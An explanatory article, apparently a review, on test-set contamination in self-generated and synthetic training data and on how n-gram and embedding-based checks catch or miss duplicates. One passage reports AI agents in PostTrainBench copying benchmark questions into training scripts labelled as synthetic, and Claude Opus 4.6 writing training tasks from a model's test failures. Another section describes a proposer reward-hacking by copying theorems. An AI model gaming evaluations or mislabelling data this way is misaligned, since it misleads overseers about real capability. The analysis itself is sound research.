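This shared origin seems to have made little difference. CompassPlay raised the MATH-500 score from 60.7% with Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty to 63.3%, a gain of 2.6 points, and raised the scores on the other four mathematics benchmarks by an average of 2.7 points. These figures are averages over three runs, which differed by several points. A model rewarded only for solving tasks, not for proposing them, scored 66.1% on MATH-500 in a single run, so the benefit of CompassPlay's reward on that benchmark is uncertain.

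The paper describes mathematics as "out-of-domain" because the solver practised only coding tasks. This is accurate for the tasks themselves, but 32 mathematics problems and their solutions helped determine which coding tasks the proposer learned to write. If those problems had come from MATH-500, the test answers would have influenced the whole curriculum, and a search of the training tasks would have missed this because they were all Python programs.

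SOAR, an earlier method that *CompassPlay* used for comparison, makes the dependence more direct. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks, measures the copy's accuracy on reference problems, and rewards the proposer for the improvement. In *CompassPlay*'s version, the reference problems came from about 370 MATH training problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts. If test items replaced them, the method would train the proposer to raise the test score.

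### Writing easier versions of unsolved problems

The self-guided self-play method in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* shows its proposer, called the conjecturer, the problems that the solver is supposed to master. These are 3,323 theorems written for the proof checker Lean. The researchers took them from a public collection, leaving out those that were easy or appeared to be false.

In each round, the solver attempts every target theorem eight times. For each target it has not yet proved, the conjecturer writes one simpler theorem that should help with the proof. The prompt forbids copies and versions that only rename the variables. The solver also attempts the new theorems, and trains on correct proofs of both new and target theorems.

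The conjecturer's reward is the product of two scores. The first is like Absolute Zero's reward, which is 1 − s for a success rate of s, or 0 if every attempt fails. Here, the easiest 30% of each batch also get 0. The second score comes from a guide, another copy of the original model. The guide gives up to 5 points for relevance to the target, 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for no unnecessary assumptions. Theorems with very complicated conclusions get 0.

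These rules give the conjecturer no reason to copy an unsolved target, because the solver would fail on the copy too, but they do reward theorems that lead toward the target. When the researchers removed the guide and took the targets out of the conjecturer's prompt, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. With both in place, the solver proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved.

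All these results concern the 3,323 targets, so the targets are also the test. This suits the paper's aim of solving as many problems as possible from a fixed set. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. But the smaller model had practised on those theorems, and on easier versions of them, throughout. The result shows that long practice can make up for size on a known set of problems, but not that the smaller model would do better on other theorems.

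*CompassPlay* also tested a version of this method, with the same 3,323 targets and the same measure of success. In this version, the conjecturer starts from a theorem that the solver has already proved, and earns more if practising the new theorem would move the solver in the same direction as practising the old proof. The easiest way to do this is to write the old theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies of their originals. In an audit of an earlier round, 77.5% became identical to their originals once the researchers standardized the names.

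To discourage copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens that the two theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either. A copy has J = 1, so it gets no reward. Copying then stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. The coding version of CompassPlay didn't need this correction, since a proposer can't copy reference problems it never sees.

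### When these designs make a test unusable

These are legitimate ways to train a model, but the reference or target problems should not then be treated as a held-out test. Although the number of targets solved is still accurate, the success rate no longer estimates how the model would do on other problems. This is true whether or not the proposer saw the problems, and even if the solver never trained on them directly.

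A developer can avoid the problem by randomly dividing the collection before training starts. Of the 3,323 theorems, 2,323 could serve as targets and 1,000 as a test. If the trained model then proved 60% of the targets and 50% of the test theorems, its estimated success rate on other theorems from the same collection would be 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The developer would also need to check for semantic duplicates across the two parts, because large collections often contain several versions of one problem. To support a claim about mathematics in general, the developer would need a test from another source.

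Developers can also target a benchmark by writing tasks that resemble its items without using the items themselves, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls "benchmaxxing". The items may still be new problems. But if developers write the tasks while looking at particular items, some tasks may be semantic duplicates of those items, and the duplicated items are no longer new.

AI agents that train other models have already used test information in the training tasks they write. *PostTrainBench* (2026) has agents improve a model through further training. An audit of their code and data found that some agents had put benchmark questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which items the model it was training had failed on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, and wrote training tasks to correct those failures.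 Such tasks need not contain any wording from the test, but they are based on the model's errors on it, so a higher score on the same items could come entirely from those corrections. Choosing among finished training runs by their test scores also lets the test guide development, even if no new tasks are written.

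## Searching training data for shared wording

A simple text search would find the benchmark questions that agents in *PostTrainBench* copied into their scripts, but not the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 created based on another model's test errors. Developers who check for contamination still rely mostly on text searches, usually for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that appear in both a test item and a training example.

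### How the search works

The search has five steps:

1. Normalize both texts, for example by putting every letter in lower case and deleting punctuation, so that formatting does not hide a match.
2. Cut each test item into overlapping runs of n words. An item of m words has m − n + 1 of them, so the baker problem, with 16 words, has four 13-word runs or nine 8-word runs.
3. Store the runs in an index, a table that returns the test items containing a given run.
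4. Go through the training data word by word, looking up the run that starts at each word.
5. Score every training example that shares a run with a test item, and remove or flag it if the score passes a threshold.

The fourth step takes about one lookup per word of training data, no matter how many test items are in the index, so the search is practical even for trillions of tokens.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made 13-word runs a common standard with *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They cut matches out of the training data, along with 200 characters on either side, but a bug left some matches in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. So they also set aside every test item that overlapped with the training data and compared the model's score on the remaining items with its score on the whole benchmark. For this they used runs of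 8 to 13 words, depending on the length of the benchmark's items, because runs shorter than 8 words matched too often by chance.

Later checks differ mainly in what they count as a match. Suppose a training example has *a* distinct runs, a test item has *b*, and *k* runs occur in both.

| Rule | Formula or procedure | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared run | k ≥ 1 | n = 13 or n = 8 |
| Share of the test item | k / b | Flag above a chosen threshold |
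| Jaccard overlap | k / (a + b − k) | Flag above a threshold, or report an average |
| Shared substring | Draw three strings from the test item and look for each in the training example | 50 characters, ignoring spaces and symbols |

OpenAI used the substring rule for GPT-4 in 2023. The share of a test item's n-grams that appear in a training example can differ widely from the Jaccard overlap when the two texts have different lengths. If a 211-word training example contains a whole 60-word test item, then for n = 8 the share is 53/53, or 1, but the Jaccard overlap is 53/204, or 0.26.

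The scan in *K2-Horizon* combines several of these ideas. It looks for shared runs of 8 tokens and extends each match token by token as far as possible. Rare runs add more to the score than common ones, and short items must match more closely than long ones. The scan also treats an item's question, answer and background passage separately. This helps with a problem Brown and colleagues found in reading tests, where the training data often contained the Wikipedia passage behind a question but not the question or its answer. The K2 team removed the whole training document when the score reached 0.85.

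The tool that the K2 team adapted uses 5-token runs for questions by default, and the baker problem shows how such a short setting can fail. The version with 15 trays, 6 rolls on each and 40 rolls sold shares the five-word run "rolls how many are left" with the original, so a simple 5-word check would flag it, even though its answer is 50 instead of 26. The same check would miss the version that begins "Twelve trays of eight rolls come out of a baker's oven", which has the same answer as the original. Shorter runs catch more light edits, but they also flag more unrelated problems that use stock phrases.

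### A ten-word programming problem

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, includes the prompt "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." Flattening [1, [2, 3]], for example, gives [1, 2, 3]. The prompt has only ten words, so it contains no 13-word run for a 13-word check to look up. An evaluator who overlooked this could report zero matches for an item that the search never covered. Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by searching for the whole item when it was shorter than 13 words. An 8-word check can search for the three 8-word runs in the prompt. Without its spaces and full stop, the prompt has 48 characters, so the 50-character rule also requires searching for the whole prompt.

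Suppose a model writes this training task: "Turn a list that contains other lists into one list holding all the same values in order." A solver that learns to do this has learned what it needs for the MBPP item, so the task is a semantic duplicate. But the two texts share only the words "a" and "list", and no two consecutive words match, so every n-gram check with n of 2 or more gives an overlap of zero.

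Indexing the benchmark's solution as well as its prompt would catch a training task that puts a new description above the same code, because a ten-line solution contains many 13-token runs. But programmers can flatten a list with a function that calls itself or with a stack of unfinished lists, and the two programs may share no long run. Even when the logic is the same, new variable names break up the runs. Code also contains stock phrases, such as the opening of a loop over a list, which produce matches between unrelated programs.

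### Reworded test questions in training data

Changing one word in every n is enough to escape a check for shared runs of n words. Three changes can hide a 40-word problem from a 13-word check, and five can hide it from an 8-word check. A language model asked to paraphrase a problem usually changes far more words than that.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to reword or translate test questions from MMLU, GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval, then fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter models on the rewritten questions. An n-gram check did not detect the reworded questions. The fine-tuned models scored about as well as GPT-4, for which OpenAI had reported 86.4% on MMLU, 92.0% on GSM8K and 67.0% on HumanEval. Without such training, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had scored 54.8%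 on MMLU and 28.7% on GSM8K.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues also searched existing datasets, using a language model to judge whether similar texts were the same problem. They found reworded versions of 8% to 18% of HumanEval's problems in large public training sets. CodeAlpaca, a set of about 20,000 programming tasks written by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems, or 12.8%. Those 21 problems are therefore not new to a model trained on CodeAlpaca. The search doesn't show whether the OpenAI model reproduced them from its training data or generated similar ones independently, which is possible because many HumanEval problems are standard exercises.

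In July 2026 a reworded test accidentally reached a released model. A German research consortium had published Soofi S, an open language model with 31.6 billion parameters, along with much of its training data. One dataset, QA-base, was meant to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. People outside the project found that it contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of graduate-level science, including questions from its hardest part, GPQA Diamond.

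Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, confirmed the finding and traced the cause. GPQA contains only test questions, but the website Hugging Face labels them "train" by default. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it treated the test questions as training data and paraphrased them.

QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data prepared for the training stage that included it, and the GPQA questions were a fraction of that. During this stage, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or 22 more correct answers out of 198. The developers were tracking benchmark scores but noticed nothing unusual, because the rise was gradual and other scores were rising too. HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and mathematics part of MMLU by 9.0. Without a second training run that leaves out the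 leaked questions, we can't tell how many of the 22 answers came from training on them.

The leak affected a published comparison. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) originally reported that the German data recipe had improved the GPQA Diamond score by 9.6 points over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. The consortium has since dropped GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models in the comparison. According to The Decoder, the ranking did not change.

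Droste and colleagues describe two new safeguards. The first is a list of the benchmark parts that developers may train on, checked against each benchmark's original publication. This addresses the cause directly. The second is an n-gram scan that compares the final training mix with every benchmark in the evaluation. The scan would catch a copied question, or a lightly edited one that kept a long enough run of words. It could still miss a thorough paraphrase or a translation, since an English question shares almost no wording with its German version.

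### Near-zero overlap as evidence

Researchers in 2026 still cite low n-gram overlap as a sign that their synthetic data is clean. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 9,225 problems on 1,179 topics and used them to train a model with 4 billion parameters. Its score rose from 65.8% to 70.1% on GPQA Diamond and from 7.3% to 9.0% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions from many fields. To check for leaks, they took each training problem's highest Jaccard overlap with any test question and averaged these values over the training problems:

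score = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxₛ J(tᵢ, s)

Here N is the number of training problems, tᵢ is one of them, s is a test question and J is the Jaccard overlap. The score was 0 for both GPQA Diamond and HLE with 13-word runs. With 8-word runs, it stayed at 0 for GPQA Diamond and rose to 7.89 × 10⁻⁶ for HLE. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the gains were unlikely to come from contamination.

The average for HLE is low enough to rule out word-for-word copies, although a few copies among thousands of clean problems can be hard to detect from an average. A single such copy among the 9,225 problems would have produced a score of at least 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 14 times the HLE figure. A 60-word test question inside a training problem of average length (211 words) would have produced about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is also above the HLE figure.

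The result is much weaker evidence about reworded questions. GPQA had been public since 2023, and the prompt asked GPT-5 for a new problem on a given topic. If GPT-5 drew on a question it had memorized, it probably worded it differently, and the overlap would still have been zero. As an invented example, suppose a generator that draws on memorized test questions passes the scan 95% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 99% of the time. An evaluator who was 50% confident that the generator had drawn on the test should still be 49% confident after a clean scan.

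Zhu and colleagues reported overlap for only two of their seven benchmarks. Among the other five, the November 2025 round of HMMT, a mathematics tournament, offers better evidence than the scan. It took place after the release of the GPT-5 version that wrote the training problems, so that version could not have memorized the tournament's questions. The trained model gained 9.7 points on this benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 18.9.

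Training data that contains no real problems can still contain ideas from test problems. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models for competitive programming on tasks, solutions and program tests that were all written by models, partly because existing collections of real problems may contain near-duplicates of benchmark items. Their larger model scored 67.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems. They acknowledge two indirect links to real problems. GPT-4o extracted programming concepts for the new tasks from 10,000 pieces of code in TACO, a collection of competition problems, and the models that wrote the tasks and solutions may also have learned from real problems. Through either link, the idea of a test problem can enter the training data without its wording, and a low n-gram overlap would not rule this out.

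*K2-Horizon* warns more explicitly that its scan will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items. This matters because the corpus contains so much model-written text. The scan found no copies of GPQA Diamond, but it would probably have missed thoroughly paraphrased questions like those in QA-base.

### What a clean scan rules out

A clean scan shows that the searched data contains no copy or near-copy of the test items in the index. The run length, normalization and threshold determine what counts as a near-copy, so saying that data passed "n-gram decontamination" means little without them. Developers may also remove matches for only some of the benchmarks they scan for. The K2 team scanned its data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, so someone who tests a K2 model on one of the others can't assume that its items were removed.

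The search also covers only the text someone gives it, which for model-written tasks usually leaves out the pretraining data of the model that wrote them. Zero overlap with the training data is equally weak evidence that a test is new when a model writes the test.

Even so, the check is worth running, because exact copies are still common. In *K2-Horizon*, the scan found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, which were then removed. About 172,000 of the matches were nearly word for word, scoring 0.95 or higher. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 85% of the matches. Two thirds of the removed documents came from four datasets, one of which was a set of synthetic data-science examples, so model-written data can contain plain copies too. The removed documents made up at most 0.026% of any category in the corpus, but there were 1,619 matches with MATH-500 alone. A match is also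 easy to confirm by reading the two texts side by side.

Searching for shared wording is more useful before a model rewrites or translates text than afterwards. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages. Models trained on the translations scored about 15% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on text originally written in the target languages. The researchers trained models with and without an n-gram filter on the English source, and ruled out leaked test items as the explanation. They released the translations unfiltered because they considered the risk low. But each translation includes the identifier of its English original, so a developer can search the English documents for test items and delete every translation of a match.

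Developers can do the same with the seed examples and documents they give to a task generator. Systems such as the Absolute Zero Reasoner use almost no such material, so the only earlier text to search is the underlying model's pretraining data, which most companies do not publish.

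## Searching training data by meaning

The invented training task about turning a list of lists into one list shares no two consecutive words with the MBPP problem about flattening a nested list, so a text search won't pair them. A search by meaning can pair them because it compares the tasks themselves rather than their wording. But it needs a model to determine whether two tasks are the same, and that model makes mistakes.

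### Retrieve by similarity, then judge

Yang, Chiang and colleagues had shown that reworded test questions escape n-gram checks. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* proposed a two-stage search. First, an embedding model turns every test item and training example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the search retrieves the training examples whose embeddings are closest to each test item's. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which CompassPlay applies to gradients. Second, a strong language model, originally GPT-4, checks whether each retrieved example is the same problem as the test item.

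The first stage makes the search feasible. Without it, a judge would have to read 90 billion pairs to check MBPP's 257 test problems against a corpus of 350 million texts. An embedding model processes each text only once, and comparing the resulting lists of numbers takes little compute. The second stage is necessary because embeddings also place texts on the same topic close together. "Flatten a nested list" and "count the levels of a nested list" would probably have similar embeddings, but learning to do one is not enough to do the other.

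Some developers leave out the judge and filter by similarity alone. *Optimsyn* (2026) describes a method for training a generator of synthetic data, which uses validation examples to estimate how useful the data is. The method removes any validation example whose similarity to a test item exceeds a fixed threshold. Results from Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that a threshold alone is a crude filter. In their data, almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore remove some harmless examples and keep many duplicates. The right threshold also depends on the embedding model, so developers can't copy it from one study to another.

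### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the two-stage search to Olmo 3, whose developers had published its training data. They took a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all the data for later training: 2 million prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Embedding this text, about 260 gigabytes, took two days on eight H100 processors.

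Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared each MBPP and CodeForces problem with 100 candidates from each of five training datasets, either the 100 closest matches or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. Flash counted a pair as a duplicate if the training task was the same as the test problem or a harder task that includes it. For example, one MBPP problem is to check whether two lists have an element in common, and a training task is to find all the elements they have in common. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then reviewed the pairs Flash had flagged.

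| Benchmark | Test items | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, short Python tasks | 257 | Every problem had at least one semantic duplicate |
| CodeForces, competitive programming | 468 | 75.9% of problems had at least one semantic duplicate |
| ZebraLogic, program-made logic puzzles | 1,000 | At least 49.5% had an exact copy in the reinforcement learning data |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | No duplicates, and no similarity above about 0.4 |

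A plain text search of the same dataset would have found the ZebraLogic copies without a search by meaning. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think training on the test puzzles was the likely cause. Reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's reasoning in general, and no one has published a run without the copies, which would separate the two effects.

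The figures for MBPP and CodeForces depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differ and only the algorithm is the same. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it with a training task that asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems become the same. But a model that has learned to compute the largest sum still has to find this conversion, so it is doubtful that learning the training task is enough to solve the test problem.

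Other MBPP problems are so basic that a match is almost inevitable, such as writing a function for the volume of a sphere. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) excludes trivial tasks from its contamination search because they appear in so many tutorials and textbooks that a match is weak evidence of a benchmark leak. That makes sense for detecting leaks, but trivial matches should count when deciding whether an item is new to a model, because the model has practised the problem wherever the example came from.

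### Wrong flags when duplicates are rare

To check the judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. Flash flagged at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts posed the same task. Flash missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs and 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training task was harder and included the test problem. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs.

These error rates do not tell us how many flags are correct, because that also depends on how common duplicates are among the pairs the judge reads. If a share π of the pairs are duplicates, the judge flags a share r of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then:

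share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Of the MBPP candidates drawn from the closest 0.1%, about 40% were duplicates. If there were none among more distant texts, that would be 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. With r = 0.835 and f = 0.055, the judge would give these results for 10,000 pairs:

| Pairs that the judge reads | True duplicates | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
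|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the closest 0.1% | 4,000 | 3,340 | 330 | 91% |
| Pairs chosen at random | 4 | 3 | 550 | 0.6% |

The same judge is reliable in the first case but useless in the second. Retrieval therefore improves accuracy as well as saving computing time, because nearly all the flags would be wrong without it.

This problem affects the CodeForces result. With 500 candidates for each of 468 problems, the judge read about 234,000 pairs, and the pipeline confirmed 1,150 duplicates, or about 0.5%. If the corpus contained no duplicates, but 0.3% of pairs received a wrong flag that survived the second review, 78% of the problems would still appear to have at least one duplicate, assuming the errors were spread evenly (1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰). The validation set had only 23 CodeForces pairs per category, too few to tell an error rate of 0.3% from zero. Some of the duplicates are certainly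 real, as 15% of the confirmed pairs are almost word-for-word restatements. Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds because the judge misses some duplicates, but that holds only if wrong flags don't outweigh the misses.

The MBPP result is more reliable. The judge flagged far more pairs than a 5.5% error rate could explain, and about 90% of the problems had a duplicate even counting only the closest match.

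Studies of contamination detectors often report F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of duplicates that get a flag):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 also depends on how common duplicates are. The judge in the table has an F1 of 0.87 on the candidates and 0.01 on random pairs. Di and colleagues report an F1 of 0.92 for their detector, which uses embeddings to narrow down the pairs and then has a language model sort them by degree of overlap. They tested it on 540 hand-labelled pairs with a similarity above 0.5, of which 49% counted as contaminated. Almost half of the contaminated pairs shared only a solution method, and 29 had the same objective, inputs and outputs.

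### What the usual filters would have removed

Spiesberger and colleagues also ran published contamination filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3's 13-word runs | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83 | 0.10 |
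| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All tested methods together | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to text filters because the Olmo team had already filtered its data, which probably removed some of the copies that such filters catch. Even so, the results show that a developer who runs only these filters will leave most semantic duplicates in place. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the documentation for nine model releases. Only Gemini 2.5's mentioned a filter based on meaning, and it did not explain how the filter worked.

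### Does training on duplicates raise scores?

A duplicate matters for evaluation only if training on it raises the score. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the four benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items) and tested it on the original items of both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to imitate. Each of the three had a control benchmark intended to test a similar skill: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

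They made the duplicates in different ways. Each MuSR mystery comes from a tree of facts that incriminate or clear the suspects, so they had a model write a new story from the same tree. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues and replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the questions and wrote different Python solutions. These are some of the results, in percent:

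| Training examples | Score before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1 → 50.4 |
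| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, the score rose by about 20 points on both halves. The unseen mysteries had no duplicates in the training set, only other mysteries built on the same template, so practising that template explains the whole gain. The quality of the worked solutions also mattered. In a shorter run on the new stories, the score reached 86.8% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.4% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Training on the texts closest to MuSR in the Olmo data, none of which were duplicates, changed the score by less than 3 points.

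Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR gain shallow generalization because the score on TrueDetective stayed flat. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, close to the 24% or so expected from random guessing, so a real improvement in reasoning about crimes might not have shown up. ARC-Challenge is also a poor control for ZebraLogic, because it tests school science instead of logic puzzles.

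Semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than 8 points. The researchers suggest that the altered puzzles and their solutions had become too different from the test. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, so many of the "unseen" ones were in its training data.

The MBPP results don't fit the pattern of shallow generalization. Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on unseen MBPP items by 7 points and on HumanEval by almost 12. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the 7-point gain is uncertain. The new solutions also had a comment explaining every line of code, which may have taught the model something useful about Python in general. If so, part of the gain came from better training examples rather than from duplicating test items.

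### A realistic dose of duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to reproduce the amount of duplication that occurs naturally. They trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's training data, then repeated the training with 500 of the examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries. Each of the 125 seen mysteries had four duplicates, matching the estimate of 4 in 10,000 from MBPP. In other runs, they used exact copies. The table shows percent accuracy on the unseen mysteries after ten passes through the data.

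| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. An earlier abstract of the paper, on co-author Gavin Leech's page *soft contamination*, gave 13 to 19 points. Part of the gap for Olmo arose because the score of the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference to Olmo's score on unseen items. When trained on exact copies, the two Qwen models scored 99% and 100% on the seen mysteries but no more than 75% on the unseen ones, so they had largely memorized the copies.

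It is less clear that the experiment used a natural rate of duplicates. The estimate of that rate comes from MBPP, which has an unusually large number of duplicates, while MuSR has none in the Olmo data. The researchers also duplicated all 125 seen items at once, so one in every 20 training examples was a murder mystery. If each of MBPP's 257 problems had duplicates at a rate of 4 in 10,000, the duplicates would make up about 10% of all training texts, unless many texts duplicate several problems at once. That seems high for a general corpus. The experiment is better evidence for the effect of adding a concentrated set of similar tasks than for the effect of stray duplicates in web text.

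All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently. The search also covered only one developer's data. Spiesberger and colleagues expect more duplicates in corpora that contain a lot of rephrased text, which is relatively scarce in Olmo 3's pretraining data. They did not search synthetic data from reinforcement learning environments.

### Filtering tasks as a model writes them

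To filter a self-generated curriculum during training, a developer can reverse the direction of the two-stage search:

1. Before training, embed all the test items.
2. When the proposer writes a task, embed it and retrieve the five closest test items.
3. Have a judge compare the task with each of the five.
4. Discard the task if the judge flags any of them, before either role trains on it.

For a run the size of SPICE, with 128 questions in each of 640 rounds, the judge would read five pairs per question, which is 640 pairs per round and about 410,000 in total. If it had a 5.5% chance of wrongly flagging each pair, independent of the others, it would discard about a quarter of the harmless questions, or 32 per round. A cheaper judge may make fewer of these errors. Spiesberger and colleagues trained small open models on their judge's labels, and the one for MBPP wrongly flagged 3 of 420 pairs,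 or 0.7%. At that rate, the filter would discard four or five harmless questions per round. But the labels came from another model, so the 0.7% measures agreement with that model, not with people.

Because the filter uses the test items, giving the proposer a low reward for a discarded task reveals information about the test. The proposer may then learn to write versions of the items that the judge doesn't recognise. Leaving discarded tasks out of the update for both roles avoids this. A developer who instead searches a log after training could still report the score without the affected test items.

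Some self-written tasks are also hard to compare with a test item. A deduction task in the Absolute Zero Reasoner is a program and an input, with no description in words, so the filter would have to compare it with the benchmark's solutions as well as its questions. If the program contains a test item's solution as one of its steps, the pair belongs to the category that the judge in the Olmo study missed most often. A judge that compares one pair at a time can also miss a series of easier variants, like those in *LADDER*, that together lead to the test problem even though none of them duplicates it.

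### A check of 1,535 terminal tasks

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a judge to check model-written tasks that existed before training. Their system of AI agents built 1,535 tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as reconciling payroll records or calibrating data from a radio telescope. Training on 2,852 records of another model attempting these tasks raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of terminal work, from 41.6% to 55.8%.

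They compared the tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks, which makes almost 5 million pairs. No pair shared a run of 13 tokens. They then had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read up to 20 of the most similar pairs for each benchmark. It flagged none of the 190 pairs it read.

This was mostly a search for shared wording, even though it used a judge, because Zou and colleagues chose the pairs by shared words and short runs of tokens, not by embeddings. A thoroughly reworded duplicate would probably never have reached the judge. The judge saw only 190 pairs for 3,251 test items, so it saw no pair at all for at least 94% of the items. Retrieving the five closest tasks for every test item would have produced 16,255 pairs, far fewer than a filter for SPICE would need.

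They also defined contamination narrowly, as copies, minor paraphrases and versions with different names, and did not mention harder tasks that include a test problem. They reported no comparison between the judge and human labels. And they searched only the task descriptions, although the model trained on full records of attempts to solve the tasks.

The check is good evidence that the training data contains no copied test items. Duplicates of GSM8K's word problems are unlikely in any case, because the training tasks are very different. Semantic duplicates of Terminal-Bench items remain possible, since the training data has the same kind of task.

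### A detector with four levels

*Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* proposes a detector designed for synthetic data, with checks at four levels. Two measure the model's behaviour, using the probabilities it gives to the words of a test item and any drop in its score when the items are paraphrased. The other two measure similarity. One flags a training example only if its embedding is close to a test item's, falls in a cluster near the benchmark and has an unusual distribution. The other compares the steps of worked solutions.

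The paper tested the detector on four kinds of contamination created for the study, using 450 items from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Method | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Related problems | Similar reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-word runs | 0.925 | 0.400 | 0.165 | 0.210 |
| Embedding search with a judge | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.550 | Not reported |
| Four-level detector | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.755 | 0.650 |

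The paper emphasizes its result for related problems, a reported improvement of 26.5 points over the best existing method. That figure uses 0.490 as the best earlier score, but the paper's own results show 0.550 for the embedding search with a judge, so the improvement is 20.5 points.

The more serious problem is that the column counts problems of a similar type to the test items, such as related programming tasks, as contamination. These are not paraphrases of the test items, and many would not be semantic duplicates. A judge that looks for duplicates is right not to flag them, but its F1 in that column falls as a result. A developer who removed everything the four-level detector flags might delete much of the legitimate practice material in the same subject.

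For paraphrases, where the definition is clear, the detector beats the embedding search with a judge by only 6.5 points. The paper doesn't report what share of the tested examples were contaminated, so these F1 scores don't show how many flags would be correct in a real training set, where duplicates are much rarer. The paper also acknowledges that real contamination may differ from the kinds it constructed.

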